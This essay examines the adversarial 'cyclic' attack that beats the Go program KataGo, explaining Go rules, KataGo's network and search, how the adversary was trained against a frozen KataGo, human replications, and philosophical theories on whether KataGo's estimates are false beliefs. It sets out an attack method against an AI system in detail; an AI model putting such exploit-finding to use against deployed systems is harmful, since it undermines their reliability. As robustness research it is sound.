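# KataGo's errors about cyclic groups in Go, and whether they are false beliefs

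## Go, KataGo and the idea of a false representation

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. David Wu introduced it in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). It learned the game by playing against copies of itself, starting from random moves. In 2022 a group of researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program loses to human amateurs, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by capturing a large ring of stones that KataGo had treated as safe.

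The natural description of such a game is that KataGo mistakenly believed the ring was safe. Whether this is literally true is a question in the philosophy of mind. Go is a good setting for this question because the rules alone determine whether a group of stones can be captured.

### The Go that the case needs

Two players, Black and White, take turns putting a stone on an empty crossing of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move, and they leave the board only by capture. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group (diagonal contact does not count). An empty crossing next to a group along a line is a liberty of that group, and the opponent captures the whole group, however large, by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass. Each player then scores one point for every crossing that their stones occupy or surround, and White, who moves second,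 gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points.

A black group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, which players call eyes. White would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but the first white stone played in either eye would have no liberties, while the group would still have the other eye as a liberty. The British Go Association's *How to Play* explains that this first stone would be self-capture, so White can never capture the group. If the group has only one eye, White can fill every outside liberty and then capture it by playing in the eye, its last liberty.

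A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it so long as its owner answers correctly, and dead if nothing its owner does will save it against correct play. Two eyes are the usual way to live, but a group can also live by capturing the stones that surround it. That leads to races, in which two neighbouring groups without eyes each try to capture the other. Here is a small one on the bottom edge of a board, with X for black stones, O for white stones and dots for empty points:

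```
O O O O X X X X
O X X X O O O X
O . . . . . . X
```

The three black stones in the middle row have three liberties, all directly below them, and so do the three white stones beside them. If the outer stones of both colours are alive, whoever moves first captures the other's three stones. If Black starts, the players take turns filling each other's liberties, and Black's third move captures the white stones while the black ones still have one liberty left.

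If the black row is one stone longer, with one more empty point beneath it, Black has four liberties against White's three and wins even if White starts. Black can leave the area alone until White fills the first liberty. From then on Black has to answer, because playing elsewhere once would leave three liberties against three with White to play, and the black row would be dead. A cyclic group, which forms a large ring around enemy stones (the inside group), can get into the same kind of race.

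### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo has two main parts. A neural network evaluates one position at a time, and a search looks ahead by running the network on positions that might arise.

The network's input describes the board using, in the 2019 version, what Wu lists as eighteen yes-or-no features for each point and ten numbers for general information such as the rules in force. The features include whether a stone of either colour is on the point, where the last five moves were played, and whether stones can be caught in a ladder (a chain of forced capture threats). Three features mark stones with one, two or three liberties, so the network receives the liberty count directly for any such stones in the diagram. The longer black row has four liberties and carries none of these three marks, just like a group with forty. No feature records which stones belong to the same group. No feature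 marks a group as alive in general either, and the closest one marks areas that an algorithm can prove safe even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row.

The network has to compute everything else itself, mostly with convolutions. A convolution gives each point new numbers calculated from the old numbers in a small square around it, using the same formula everywhere on the board. KataGo's first layer uses five-by-five squares. The layers after it are grouped into blocks, each with two convolutions that use three-by-three squares. The largest network of 2019 had 20 such blocks, the one that Wang and colleagues mainly attacked had 40, and one released in May 2023 had 60. Information about a stone therefore spreads outward by two points per block and can cross a full-sized board after eight blocks. A few blocks also take the average and the maximum of some of the numbers over the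 whole board and feed the result back to every point. This gives each point some global context but drops where on the board things were.

At the end of these layers sit several output units, or heads. Self-play supplies the answers that training compares them with:

| Head | Output | What training compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | a probability for each possible move | how the search divided its effort among the moves on that turn |
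| Value | the probability of winning | who won that self-play game |
| Ownership | for each point, a number from −1 (opponent's) to 1 (own) | who owned that point when the game ended |
| Score | a probability for each final margin | the margin by which that game ended |

The policy head also predicts the opponent's next reply, to help the network learn. The value head's training penalty is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual result. When the network gives a player a 99% chance of winning, the penalty is about 0.01 if that player wins and 4.6 if that player loses. Training therefore penalizes confident errors heavily, but only if they occur in the training games. The ownership head has a penalty of the same form for each point on the board. Wu added it because a win or loss doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged,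 whereas ownership allows the correction to be applied there.

Go players call a group "alive" if it is safe under correct play, and none of these targets measures that. The ownership target records who owned a point at the end of one game between two copies of KataGo. If both copies miss a capture, the stones stay on the board and the target assigns those points to the stones' owner.

The heads also differ in what they do during a game. Wang and colleagues write that the auxiliary heads only speed up training and have no part in actual play. If this is right about the ownership head, the output that looks most like an opinion about a particular group is not used to choose moves. The claim is too broad for the score, however, because the search uses the network's predicted score to aim for a mixture of winning and winning by more, as Wu describes in an appendix.

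The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step of search, or playout, starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At every position on the way it takes the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimate over the positions already examined after move *c*, P(c) is the policy head's probability for the move, N(c) is the number of playouts that have gone through it, also called its visit count, and N is the total number of playouts for all the moves available at that point. When a playout reaches a position outside the tree, the search adds the position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages for the moves that led to it. At the end of the search, KataGo generally plays the move with the most playouts.

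A hypothetical example shows how much the search depends on the network. Suppose only one move saves a group, and the policy head gives it a probability of one in a thousand. After 100 playouts, the second term of the formula for this untried move is 1.1 × 0.001 × 10, or 0.011, on a scale where a loss counts as −1 and a win as 1. The search will not try the move unless the other moves begin to look bad. They may not, because the same value head evaluates the positions that follow them, and if it misrates the group now, it will probably keep misrating it until the search reaches the capture itself. At a million playouts the term would be 1.1, and the search would have tried the move long before then.

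Even so, search makes KataGo much stronger in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 40-block network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, and well above the best humans with 4,096 visits per move.

In self-play, the policy head learns to predict the result of the search. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. KataGo's main run in 2019 lasted 19 days and produced 4.2 million games. On a random quarter of turns, the program searched deeply (600 playouts at first, later 1,000) and recorded the position for training. On the other turns it searched briefly so that it could play more games. To add variety, Wu had the program mix random noise into the policy probabilities, force a few playouts on moves it would otherwise have neglected, and begin some games from unusual openings.

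KataGo also played every game to the end, because it needed the final ownership to learn from. But once the losing side's estimated chances had stayed below 5% for five turns in a row, it searched less and recorded fewer positions, down to about a tenth of the usual number. This saves computation when a game really is over, but it also means that positions KataGo wrongly rates as settled tend to contribute less to its training.

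### False representations and other failures

Wang and colleagues mention in passing that on online Go servers, KataGo can propose "which stones it believes are dead". People who work with Go programs often talk this way, and it may be only a manner of speaking. Taking "believes" literally requires two notions from philosophy.

The content of a state is how it presents the world as being, which determines what would make it true or false. A state misrepresents when its content is false of the thing it is about, whether or not any deceit is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that a cat is there. Her belief is about the fox, but its content is that a cat is there, so it is false. This depends on the exact content of her belief, which would have been true if it had meant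 "a cat or a small fox is there". Many philosophers also hold that a state that could not be false under any circumstances would not be a representation.

It is much harder to say what the content is with animals. A frog will snap at a pellet that someone flicks past it. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) observed in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that a frog leaps at any object the size of an insect or worm if it moves like one. They also recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. One kind of fibre did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

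A frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken about the world if its inner state means "there is a fly" or "there is food". If the state means "there is something small, dark and moving", the frog is right about the pellet, even though the pellet isn't food. Philosophers have defended each of these readings, and the snap is consistent with all of them. KataGo raises the same difficulty, because its network could be registering either "this group cannot be captured" or "this group usually survives in self-play".

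Lettvin and colleagues also noticed that frogs will starve to death surrounded by food that does not move. This looks like a different sort of failure. The frog seems to have no representation of the motionless flies as anything at all. As far as anyone can tell, it does not mistake them for something inedible.

Many different failures can lead to the same bad move. In the race, White fills a liberty of the longer black row. Black has to answer but plays on the far side of the board, and the row is lost. We can't tell from the move alone which failure caused it.

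Black may have counted four liberties where there were only three. That count is a false representation, and it explains the move, because playing elsewhere would have been safe with four. Alternatively, Black may never have looked at that part of the board. The failure is then a missing representation, like the starving frog's. Black has no wrong opinion about the row in that case, though the gap may well lead to another wrong opinion, such as that the game is won.

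A third player counts correctly and decides to answer, but puts the stone down one line off, which is a slip in carrying out a procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes beliefs, which people assess as true or false, from instructions to the muscles, which they assess as correctly or incorrectly executed. Slips can also happen in thought. Someone who knows how to count liberties may lose their place halfway round a long group and end up with a false count. The slip and the false representation are then two stages of one failure, so an explanation of the error doesn't have to choose between them. A neural network could fail in this way too, if its layers carry out a procedure for counting liberties that works on most shapes but breaks down on a few.

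Finally, Black may see that the row will die and play elsewhere anyway, out of boredom or bravado. The move is bad, but Black's view of the board is correct. KataGo does something comparable in training, where it picks its moves partly at random for variety and so sometimes plays a move that its search rates below another.

We can't ask KataGo what it thought, as we could a human player, but we can read its outputs, and they count against the idea that it represented the position correctly and still chose a bad move. Wang and colleagues found that the program typically put its chances of winning above 99% for most of a game it lost, often until one move before the ring was captured. Losing the ring decides the game, so the estimate should have dropped sooner if the network had represented the danger anywhere that affects the value head.

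The 99% estimate fits all three of the other explanations: the network may represent the ring as safe, it may not represent the ring as a single group at all, or it may use a tally that goes wrong on rings. A single loss doesn't show that the estimate was false, just as one wet day doesn't refute a forecaster who gave a 1% chance of rain. Hundreds of such games, nearly all of them lost, are much harder to reconcile with that estimate.

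The mistake that needs explaining happens when KataGo could still save the ring but plays elsewhere. Once the ring is dead, leaving it undefended is no mistake, because no defence exists. When KataGo misses the saving move, it might have a false representation of the ring, have no representation of it, be using a procedure that normally works but fails here, or represent the board correctly and still play badly.

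## How the cyclic attack beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program, which they call the adversary, to beat a version of KataGo, which they call the victim. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass. Its training rewarded only wins against KataGo, so it could succeed by finding positions that KataGo handles badly, without learning to play Go well.

### Training the adversary

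The adversary trained by playing against KataGo instead of copies of itself. KataGo's network stayed frozen, so KataGo could not learn from its losses. The adversary's network started with random weights and had only 6 blocks, while the KataGo network it finally had to beat had 40. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because Wang and colleagues wanted it to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

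The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, but it could not read the numbers inside the network. On its own turns, the adversary's search picked moves by nearly the same formula as KataGo's. On KataGo's turns, it ran KataGo's network and drew a move at random according to the policy head's probabilities, instead of looking for the opponent's best reply as an ordinary search would.

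This lets the adversary choose traps that fail against the right answer. An ordinary search rejects such traps because it assumes that the opponent will find that answer. Suppose, as before, that KataGo's policy head gives the one saving move a probability of one in a thousand. The adversary's search will then almost always reach the capture and rate the trap highly. The adversary's predictions of KataGo's moves are accurate when KataGo plays without search. When KataGo does search, it often finds better moves than its policy head proposes, so the adversary underrates it.

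An adversary network that starts from random numbers would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and learn little from them. It therefore trained first against a weak 6-block network from early in KataGo's training, which played without search. Each time the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network, until it reached the strongest rated one of 2022. It then kept playing that network as the network's search increased from 2 visits per move to 131,072.

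The same method had already produced the pass attack, which took much less computation than the cyclic attack. That adversary secured one corner, left a few stones scattered in the large area that KataGo controlled, and waited for KataGo to pass. Then it passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules used, stones stay on the board unless an algorithm can prove them dead, so KataGo did not score the points around the scattered stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

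The pass attack exposes a real error, even though human players would have agreed to remove the scattered stones, because KataGo had trained on these rules and Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make it play by human conventions. KataGo won only three of 250 games, yet after its final move its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. However, the error is about how the game will be scored, not whether a group can survive. It also disappears with very little search, as the pass attack never worked once KataGo had 32 visits per move.

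Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it still has legal moves outside its own secure territory, and the pass attack lost all 1,000 games against this defended version. They trained a new adversary against it, which learned to capture rings. Its training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computation they estimated for training KataGo. It needed about a million games, compared with about 57 million for KataGo.

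A Go expert on the team reviewed games sampled at intervals during the new adversary's training and found no consistent strategy in the early ones. About 40% of the way through, the adversary was luring KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, amid many loose stones that KataGo could have captured. Some of these groups were rings, but most were not. Halfway through, the adversary was relying mostly on rings.

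So KataGo without search also misjudges some large groups of other shapes. Those earlier attacks almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The ring attack worked at that setting, but only near the end of training, when the adversary had learned to make the decisive move more moves before the capture.

Using 600 visits per move, the finished adversary won all 1,048 games against defended KataGo playing without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the defended version and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the undefended version. The defended version's extra passing rule therefore does not explain the losses. KataGo still lost most of its games at 10 million visits.

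### A ring captured, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a 6-dan amateur, annotates a typical game on the *Game analysis* page of the project's website. KataGo played Black, with the passing rule and 1,600 visits per move, against a slightly earlier version of the adversary.

White opened badly. By move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%, and Pelrine thinks a human in a high-level match would also have had a large advantage in that position. At move 20 White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board that was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helps the attack later, because a player who is already strong in an area can safely ignore several moves there.

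The small group was the inside group, which White began to use at move 74. Over more than a hundred moves, White led Black into forming a closed ring of stones in the top left and gradually surrounded it. The ring now had White stones inside and outside, and no link to Black's other stones.

Black's last chance to save the ring was move 189. Pelrine marks a point where Black could have saved it and gone on to win by a huge margin, and he thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found such a move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that it had no defence. (The commentary at one point attributes move 189 to the adversary, but Black plays the odd-numbered moves, and the caption in the published paper attributes the mistake to the victim.) The game lasted another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

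Before move 189, a high estimate of Black's chances was defensible as a judgment of the position, because Black was winning if it defended the ring in time. The same estimate was badly wrong as a forecast of what KataGo would actually do. After move 189, Black was lost even with perfect play, so an estimate near 99% was wrong in both senses.

KataGo wins some games against the adversary, but these wins do not clearly show that it recognized the danger. Wang and colleagues examined ten of them. In every one, the adversary had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but failed to, sometimes because its search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. These moves may have been a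 defence, but players also tidy up in this way when they are far ahead.

During the adversary's training, the early 6-block network began to hold out better than the stronger networks against the traps for large groups. The team attributes this to its many needless defensive moves, typical of human beginners, some of which happened to save the group. This is another reason why a saved ring is weak evidence that the network represented the threat to it.

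### How late the estimate falls

The annotated game has only one figure for KataGo's estimate. *Game analysis* follows the estimate more closely in a second game, which Wang and colleagues picked at random. In that game, KataGo played White without the passing rule and with 4,096 visits per move.

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
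| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |
| 273 | the adversary captures the ring |

These swings came during a ko fight. In a ko, the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the rules forbid recapturing immediately, and each player makes a threat elsewhere first. A ko can change the fate of a large group from one move to the next, so some of the swings may reflect real changes on the board. Without knowing which moves would still have saved the ring, it is hard to tell which of KataGo's high estimates were false when it made them.

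KataGo's estimates were certainly overconfident. A well-calibrated forecast of 99% will later fall to 1% in only about one case in a hundred, but KataGo's estimate fell that far twice in under twenty moves. Over the same moves, the adversary's estimates were less extreme and changed much more slowly.

However, the adversary's network learned to predict who wins when the adversary plays KataGo, so its estimates reflect KataGo's likely mistakes as well as the position. If it gives the adversary a good chance of winning while the ring can still be saved, this may mean only that KataGo usually fails to save it. The comparison does show that a network much smaller than KataGo's can learn to forecast these games with less extreme swings.

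A single game could be unusual, so Wang and colleagues also averaged over many games, scoring KataGo's estimates with the same kind of penalty used to train its value head. In games that the adversary won, the penalty was high for most of the game and fell to the level of ordinary self-play only 40 to 50 moves before the end. This is late relative to the ring's capture, because these games usually continue long after KataGo loses the ring. In the second game, KataGo lost the ring at move 273 and play lasted until move 347.

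More typically, the estimate drops only once, from above 99%, just before the capture. By then the search needs to look only a move or so ahead to reach the capture, so the estimate can drop even if the network's judgement of the ring has not changed.

### The adversary against humans and other programs

The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice who helped create it, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White, according to the website's *Human games* page. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, which ranked it at around 17 kyu. That is still a novice's grade, since amateur grades run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upward.

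The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped it much, given how badly it does even against some older KataGo networks. KataGo beats the best humans, the adversary beats KataGo, and novices beat the adversary, so general skill at Go cannot explain all three results. The adversary's record on small boards also suggests that its wins depend on the rings, because it builds them only on boards of at least 12 lines by 12, the same sizes on which it wins.

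Wang and colleagues then tested the adversary on two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It won far more often against KataGo, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary may win less often against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo because they judge rings better than KataGo does, or because they keep making moves that its search did not predict, so it fails to get its rings built and captured.

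For Leela Zero, Pelrine's games favour the second explanation. He worked out the method by studying the adversary's game records, then played without computer help. He beat Leela Zero when it was using 100,000 visits per move, and he won 6 of 9 games against it at 4,096 visits. He also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits. That version of KataGo used a newer network, which David Wu had trained for a tournament and which should be at least as strong as the one in the main experiments.

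Pelrine's method has the same stages as the adversary's. He sets up an inside group, lures the program into surrounding it, surrounds the resulting ring, and makes the capture certain before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In the game against KataGo, the inside group was in place by move 36. At move 95, he had arranged the position so that closing the ring was KataGo's best move. KataGo's mistake came later, when it failed to defend the ring. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

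Pelrine played 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available there at the time. He won 14. In the other game he also captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

He then gave the same program a handicap of extra stones, placed on the board before play began, and won after giving it three, then five, then nine. A human professional with a nine-stone handicap would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, the program surrounded the inside group from the beginning, which made that group slightly harder to set up. By move 141 Pelrine had closed a very leaky encirclement around the ring. The program could easily have made the ring safe from within or captured important stones around it, but it did neither. By move 227 it had lost the ring and resigned.

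Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The human wins also show that the adversary's success did not depend on a few freak sequences of moves that happen to upset KataGo's particular network, which it could have found through its unlimited access to that network. Pelrine had no such access during his games, and he had learned a general plan that he could carry out in different positions against different programs.

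### Human results in 2026

KataGo's developers have trained it on ring positions since December 2022, but this has not removed the weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a further-trained adversary won 65% of its games against a December 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

In August, Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that humans can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be idiots (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He said researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and people then found that they too could win by playing chaotically and letting the program follow along until it collapses. He added that they could win even after giving the program nine stones.

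Ke probably had the cyclic attack in mind, since the weak program, the human imitators and the nine stones all match it, though the report does not mention rings. His recipe leaves out the important part, because bad moves alone are not enough. Wang and colleagues also tested simple scripts that played at random, went around the edge of the board or mirrored KataGo's moves, and none of them did well against defended KataGo, even when it played without search. Ke added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known of the bug. He may be right, but the team did not test AlphaGo.

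In July the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 or 18 points, and five hours of thinking time. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards with 20 seconds per move, and it had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026).

Shin lost the first game after a mistake at move 90 forced him to attack one of KataGo's groups in the centre, and the attack failed. KataGo is very good at rescuing surrounded groups in normal play, which makes its failure with cyclic groups stranger.

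Shin won the second game by 4.5 points, the first official win over KataGo by any professional, according to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026). He had chosen a long standard opening sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains. He won the third game by 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes it as a contest over territory without fierce fighting in the middle game, which fit Shin's stated plan to avoid battles.

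Shin's wins did not resemble the cyclic attack. An attacker who uses a ring is usually far behind until the capture and far ahead after it. In the sample games at 4,096 visits on the website's page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary's winning margins range from 47.5 to 133.5 points. Shin was ahead from the start, and in both of his wins KataGo reduced the lead his handicap had given him but did not erase it. His victory shows roughly how large a handicap the best human needs under those conditions. It is not evidence of whether KataGo in 2026 still misjudges rings, because he won without capturing one.

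## The view that KataGo is wrong by the standard its training set

Training gave KataGo's value head the function of predicting who would win a game. Several philosophers hold that a state can be false because it fails to perform a function of this kind. Their theories, known as teleosemantics, derive a state's content from its function, and its function from the history that produced it. These philosophers wrote mostly about animals, so applying their theories to KataGo means extending them. Whether KataGo is wrong under these theories depends on exactly what the value head's function was. On one plausible answer, its 99% estimates may have been right.

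### How a function makes error possible

Biologists say that the pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, even when the gland is damaged and cannot secrete any. Philosophers usually explain this by saying that earlier pineal glands secreted melatonin, which helped the animals that had them, so natural selection preserved the gland. Ruth Millikan stresses in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that her definition of function depends on an item's history and not merely on what it can do now.

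Fred Dretske used this gap between function and performance to explain false representation. His paper "Misrepresentation" (1986) starts from natural signs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In Dretske's sense, a state indicates a condition only if, given suitable background circumstances, the condition holds whenever the state occurs, so a state cannot indicate something falsely. But a state misrepresents when it has the function of indicating something and fails to do so on a particular occasion.

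Learning can give a state its function, as evolution can. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates Dretske's later work with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at a pellet, finds it palatable, and gradually forms a connection between that state and pecking. The connection forms because the state occurs when red pellets are present, so Dretske concludes that the state has come to represent them. If the state later occurs when no pellet is present, the bird has made a mistake.

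Dretske saw a difficulty in his own proposal. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets, which draw them toward magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby will lead them up to their deaths. This is misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they are working perfectly if their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The history fits both descriptions, since the magnets kept the bacteria away from oxygen by lining up with the field.

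Millikan's "Biosemantics" (1989) explains what a state means in such cases by looking at the system that uses it. A frog's prey-catching system has the function of feeding the frog. It can do this in the way that helped earlier frogs only if food is there when the signal from the eye arrives, so the signal means that food is there. A frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore wrong. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) treats the alarm calls of vervet monkeys similarly. The monkeys run into the trees at one call and look up at another. The first call is true if there is a leopard and the second if there is an eagle, because those are the circumstances that the responses suit.

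Karen Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) gives the frog's signal a different content, based on what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. That system has never been able to detect nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. On her account, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there, so the frog is right about the pellet. The frog would be wrong if the same signal occurred in response to something large and looming.

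Shea (2018), in *Functions for Representation*, a chapter of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from what a whole system achieves. An outcome is a "task function" if the system produces it robustly, from varied inputs and in varied conditions, and if natural selection, learning, or the outcome's contribution to the individual's survival has stabilized it. Deliberate design can also provide a task function. In a reply to critics, Shea explains that task functions determine which outcomes count as successes, and correct representation then helps to explain those successes. Winning at Go looks like a task function of KataGo. It wins from a wide variety of positions, training reinforced the play that won, and Wu designed it to win.

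### Whether training can create a function

Training a neural network preserves combinations of weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) that have the right effects and modifies the others. Butlin argues that this gives the surviving features functions, much as natural selection does.

Suppose KataGo's value head gives Black a 60% chance of winning from some position, and Black goes on to win. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have increased the 60%, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After millions of games, the weights have the values they do because those values produced estimates that fitted the results. On this account, fitting the results is therefore the value head's function, and an estimate that does not fit is a failure by the head's own standard. Butlin sets representation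 aside in his paper, so getting from a failed function to a false content requires a theory like Dretske's or Shea's.

Someone might object that gradient descent doesn't select anything, because it keeps altering a single network, whereas natural selection works on a population in which some organisms leave more offspring than others. Butlin grants that the analogy is imperfect but thinks it holds in the respects that matter, because in both processes feedback from the environment determines which features persist, and both can build up complex adaptations.

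An effect can explain why something persists without being its function. In an example that Butlin cites, a hose goes on leaking gas because the fumes overcome everyone sent to fix it, but overcoming people is not the leak's function. Part of Butlin's reply is that learning, unlike the leak, exists for a purpose, whether evolution or an engineer provided it. An engineer's purpose, however, may differ from what the learning procedure rewards.

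KataGo's network was frozen when it played the adversary, but Butlin holds that a trained system which can no longer learn is still an agent, since its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. He also distinguishes the functions of a system's parts from the goals of the whole system. By his criteria, KataGo would have the goal of winning, while its value head would have the function of forecasting. When KataGo loses a game, it fails to reach its goal, but it doesn't follow that the forecast was false.

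Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a theory like Millikan's to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand in for words inside language programs. Mallory concludes that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. On this account, the embedding for "cat" describes people's use of the word, not the animal itself. A similarly modest account of KataGo would treat its estimates as descriptions of self-play games.

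### Best play or KataGo's own play

Go has no chance or hidden information, so with perfect play on both sides a given position always has the same winner. A high estimate for Black might mean that Black wins with perfect play. The percentage would then be a degree of confidence in that claim, which is either true or false.

Alternatively, it might mean that Black usually wins when KataGo plays both sides. KataGo's play in training is partly random, so the percentage can be the share of games that Black would win if two copies played on from the position many times.

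Butlin's account of reinforcement learning contains the same distinction. The expected reward for an action depends on how the system will play afterwards, so an action can have one value under the system's present policy and another under the best possible policy. In Monte Carlo control, a program plays repeatedly with a fixed policy, averages the results to estimate each action's value under that policy, and then improves the policy. KataGo's value head also learns from the final results of its own games.

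The training penalty favours the self-play reading. Suppose Black wins a fraction q of the self-play games from some position, and the network gives Black a probability of p. The average penalty is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The penalty's derivative with respect to the estimate p is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, where q is the share of self-play games that Black wins. The derivative is zero only when p = q, where the penalty is lowest, so gradient descent pushes the estimate toward q even where best play would give the opposite result.

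Suppose a black ring is already dead, White can win only by capturing it, and White misses the capture in 99 of every 100 games that KataGo plays against itself. An estimate that Black has a 99% chance of winning gets an average penalty of about 0.06. An estimate of 1%, which is much closer to the truth about best play, gets 4.56. If the network arrived at the 1% estimate, training on these games would remove it.

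The next table shows when a 99% estimate for the ring's owner is right on each reading, assuming that the ring decides the game.

| The ring | Does KataGo capture it when playing the other side? | 99% as a claim about best play | 99% as a claim about self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| can still be saved | almost never | right | right |
| can still be saved | often | right | wrong |
| is dead | almost never | wrong | right |
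| is dead | often | wrong | wrong |

After move 189 of the game that Pelrine annotated, KataGo's ring was dead, so its estimate was wrong about the result under best play. Whether it was also wrong about the result under self-play depends on how a second copy of KataGo would have played White. The copy would have used the same network and rated Black's position just as highly. Its search might have given very few playouts to the moves leading to the capture until the capture was close, and by then White might have lost the chance to make it.

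If so, KataGo is in the position of Dretske's bacteria, and the adversary is the bar magnet. In training, KataGo's only evidence about who was winning a position was the result of a game against itself. Those results usually agree with best play because a strong opponent punishes most mistakes. The adversary found positions where they differ, and the value head's training history is consistent with its job being to predict either the result of self-play or the result of best play.

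Wang and colleagues note that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable strategy, which is some reason to prefer the best-play reading. The two readings would agree for a program that had reached that point, since its self-play would be best play. But KataGo's training stopped short of it, and on these theories the actual training history is what counts.

A better argument starts from KataGo's purpose. Wu used self-play to produce a strong player, not a program that forecasts its own games. If Butlin is right that forms of learning themselves have functions, the function of KataGo's training was to make it strong. Neander gives a similar explanation of why vision represents objects and not the light they reflect. She says the visual system evolved to respond to light because this was a way of responding to objects. By analogy, the value head learned to predict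 the results of self-play games because this was a way of telling good positions from bad ones.

Millikan's theory points in the same direction if we consider KataGo's matches. The search uses the value estimates to pick winning moves. Forecasts of self-play would be little help against humans or other programs unless they usually agreed with what would happen against any strong opponent. Agreement with best play therefore helps to explain why KataGo beats other players. But during training KataGo's only opponent was itself, and agreement with self-play is enough to explain why training kept the weights.

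If the function comes only from gradient descent, the self-play reading is better supported, because training never compared an estimate with best play. The best-play reading also needs the designer's purpose. Shea's theory allows for design functions, so it is reasonable to include that purpose, but KataGo's error is then partly a failure to be what Wu wanted.

If a network's estimate is about how its own games would go, as the self-play reading holds, then two very different estimates of the same position could both be right. A network from 2022 might give the owner of a dead ring a 99% chance of winning and a later network might give the same player 5%, and the estimates would not conflict. This is awkward for the self-play reading, because most Go players would say that the later network had corrected a mistake.

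KataGo played only against itself in training, so nothing in its history supports reading the estimate as being about the game in progress against whoever the opponent is. On that reading, the estimate would be false in nearly every loss to the adversary.

On all these readings, the value estimate is about who wins, not directly about the ring. The ownership head's output is closer to being about the ring, but its training targets also came from finished self-play games, so the same two readings are possible for it.

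### When training games began with rings

Wu's retraining is relevant to whether copies of KataGo shared the blind spot. From December 2022, KataGo's training run started a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from positions containing cyclic groups. About two months later, Wu reported on the forum LessWrong that the policy and value predictions had shifted dramatically in many of these positions. The predictions were still improving with each new network, although some kinds of position seemed harder to learn.

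The best-play reading explains this easily. The old estimates were false, and the new ones came closer to the truth once KataGo had enough relevant games to learn from.

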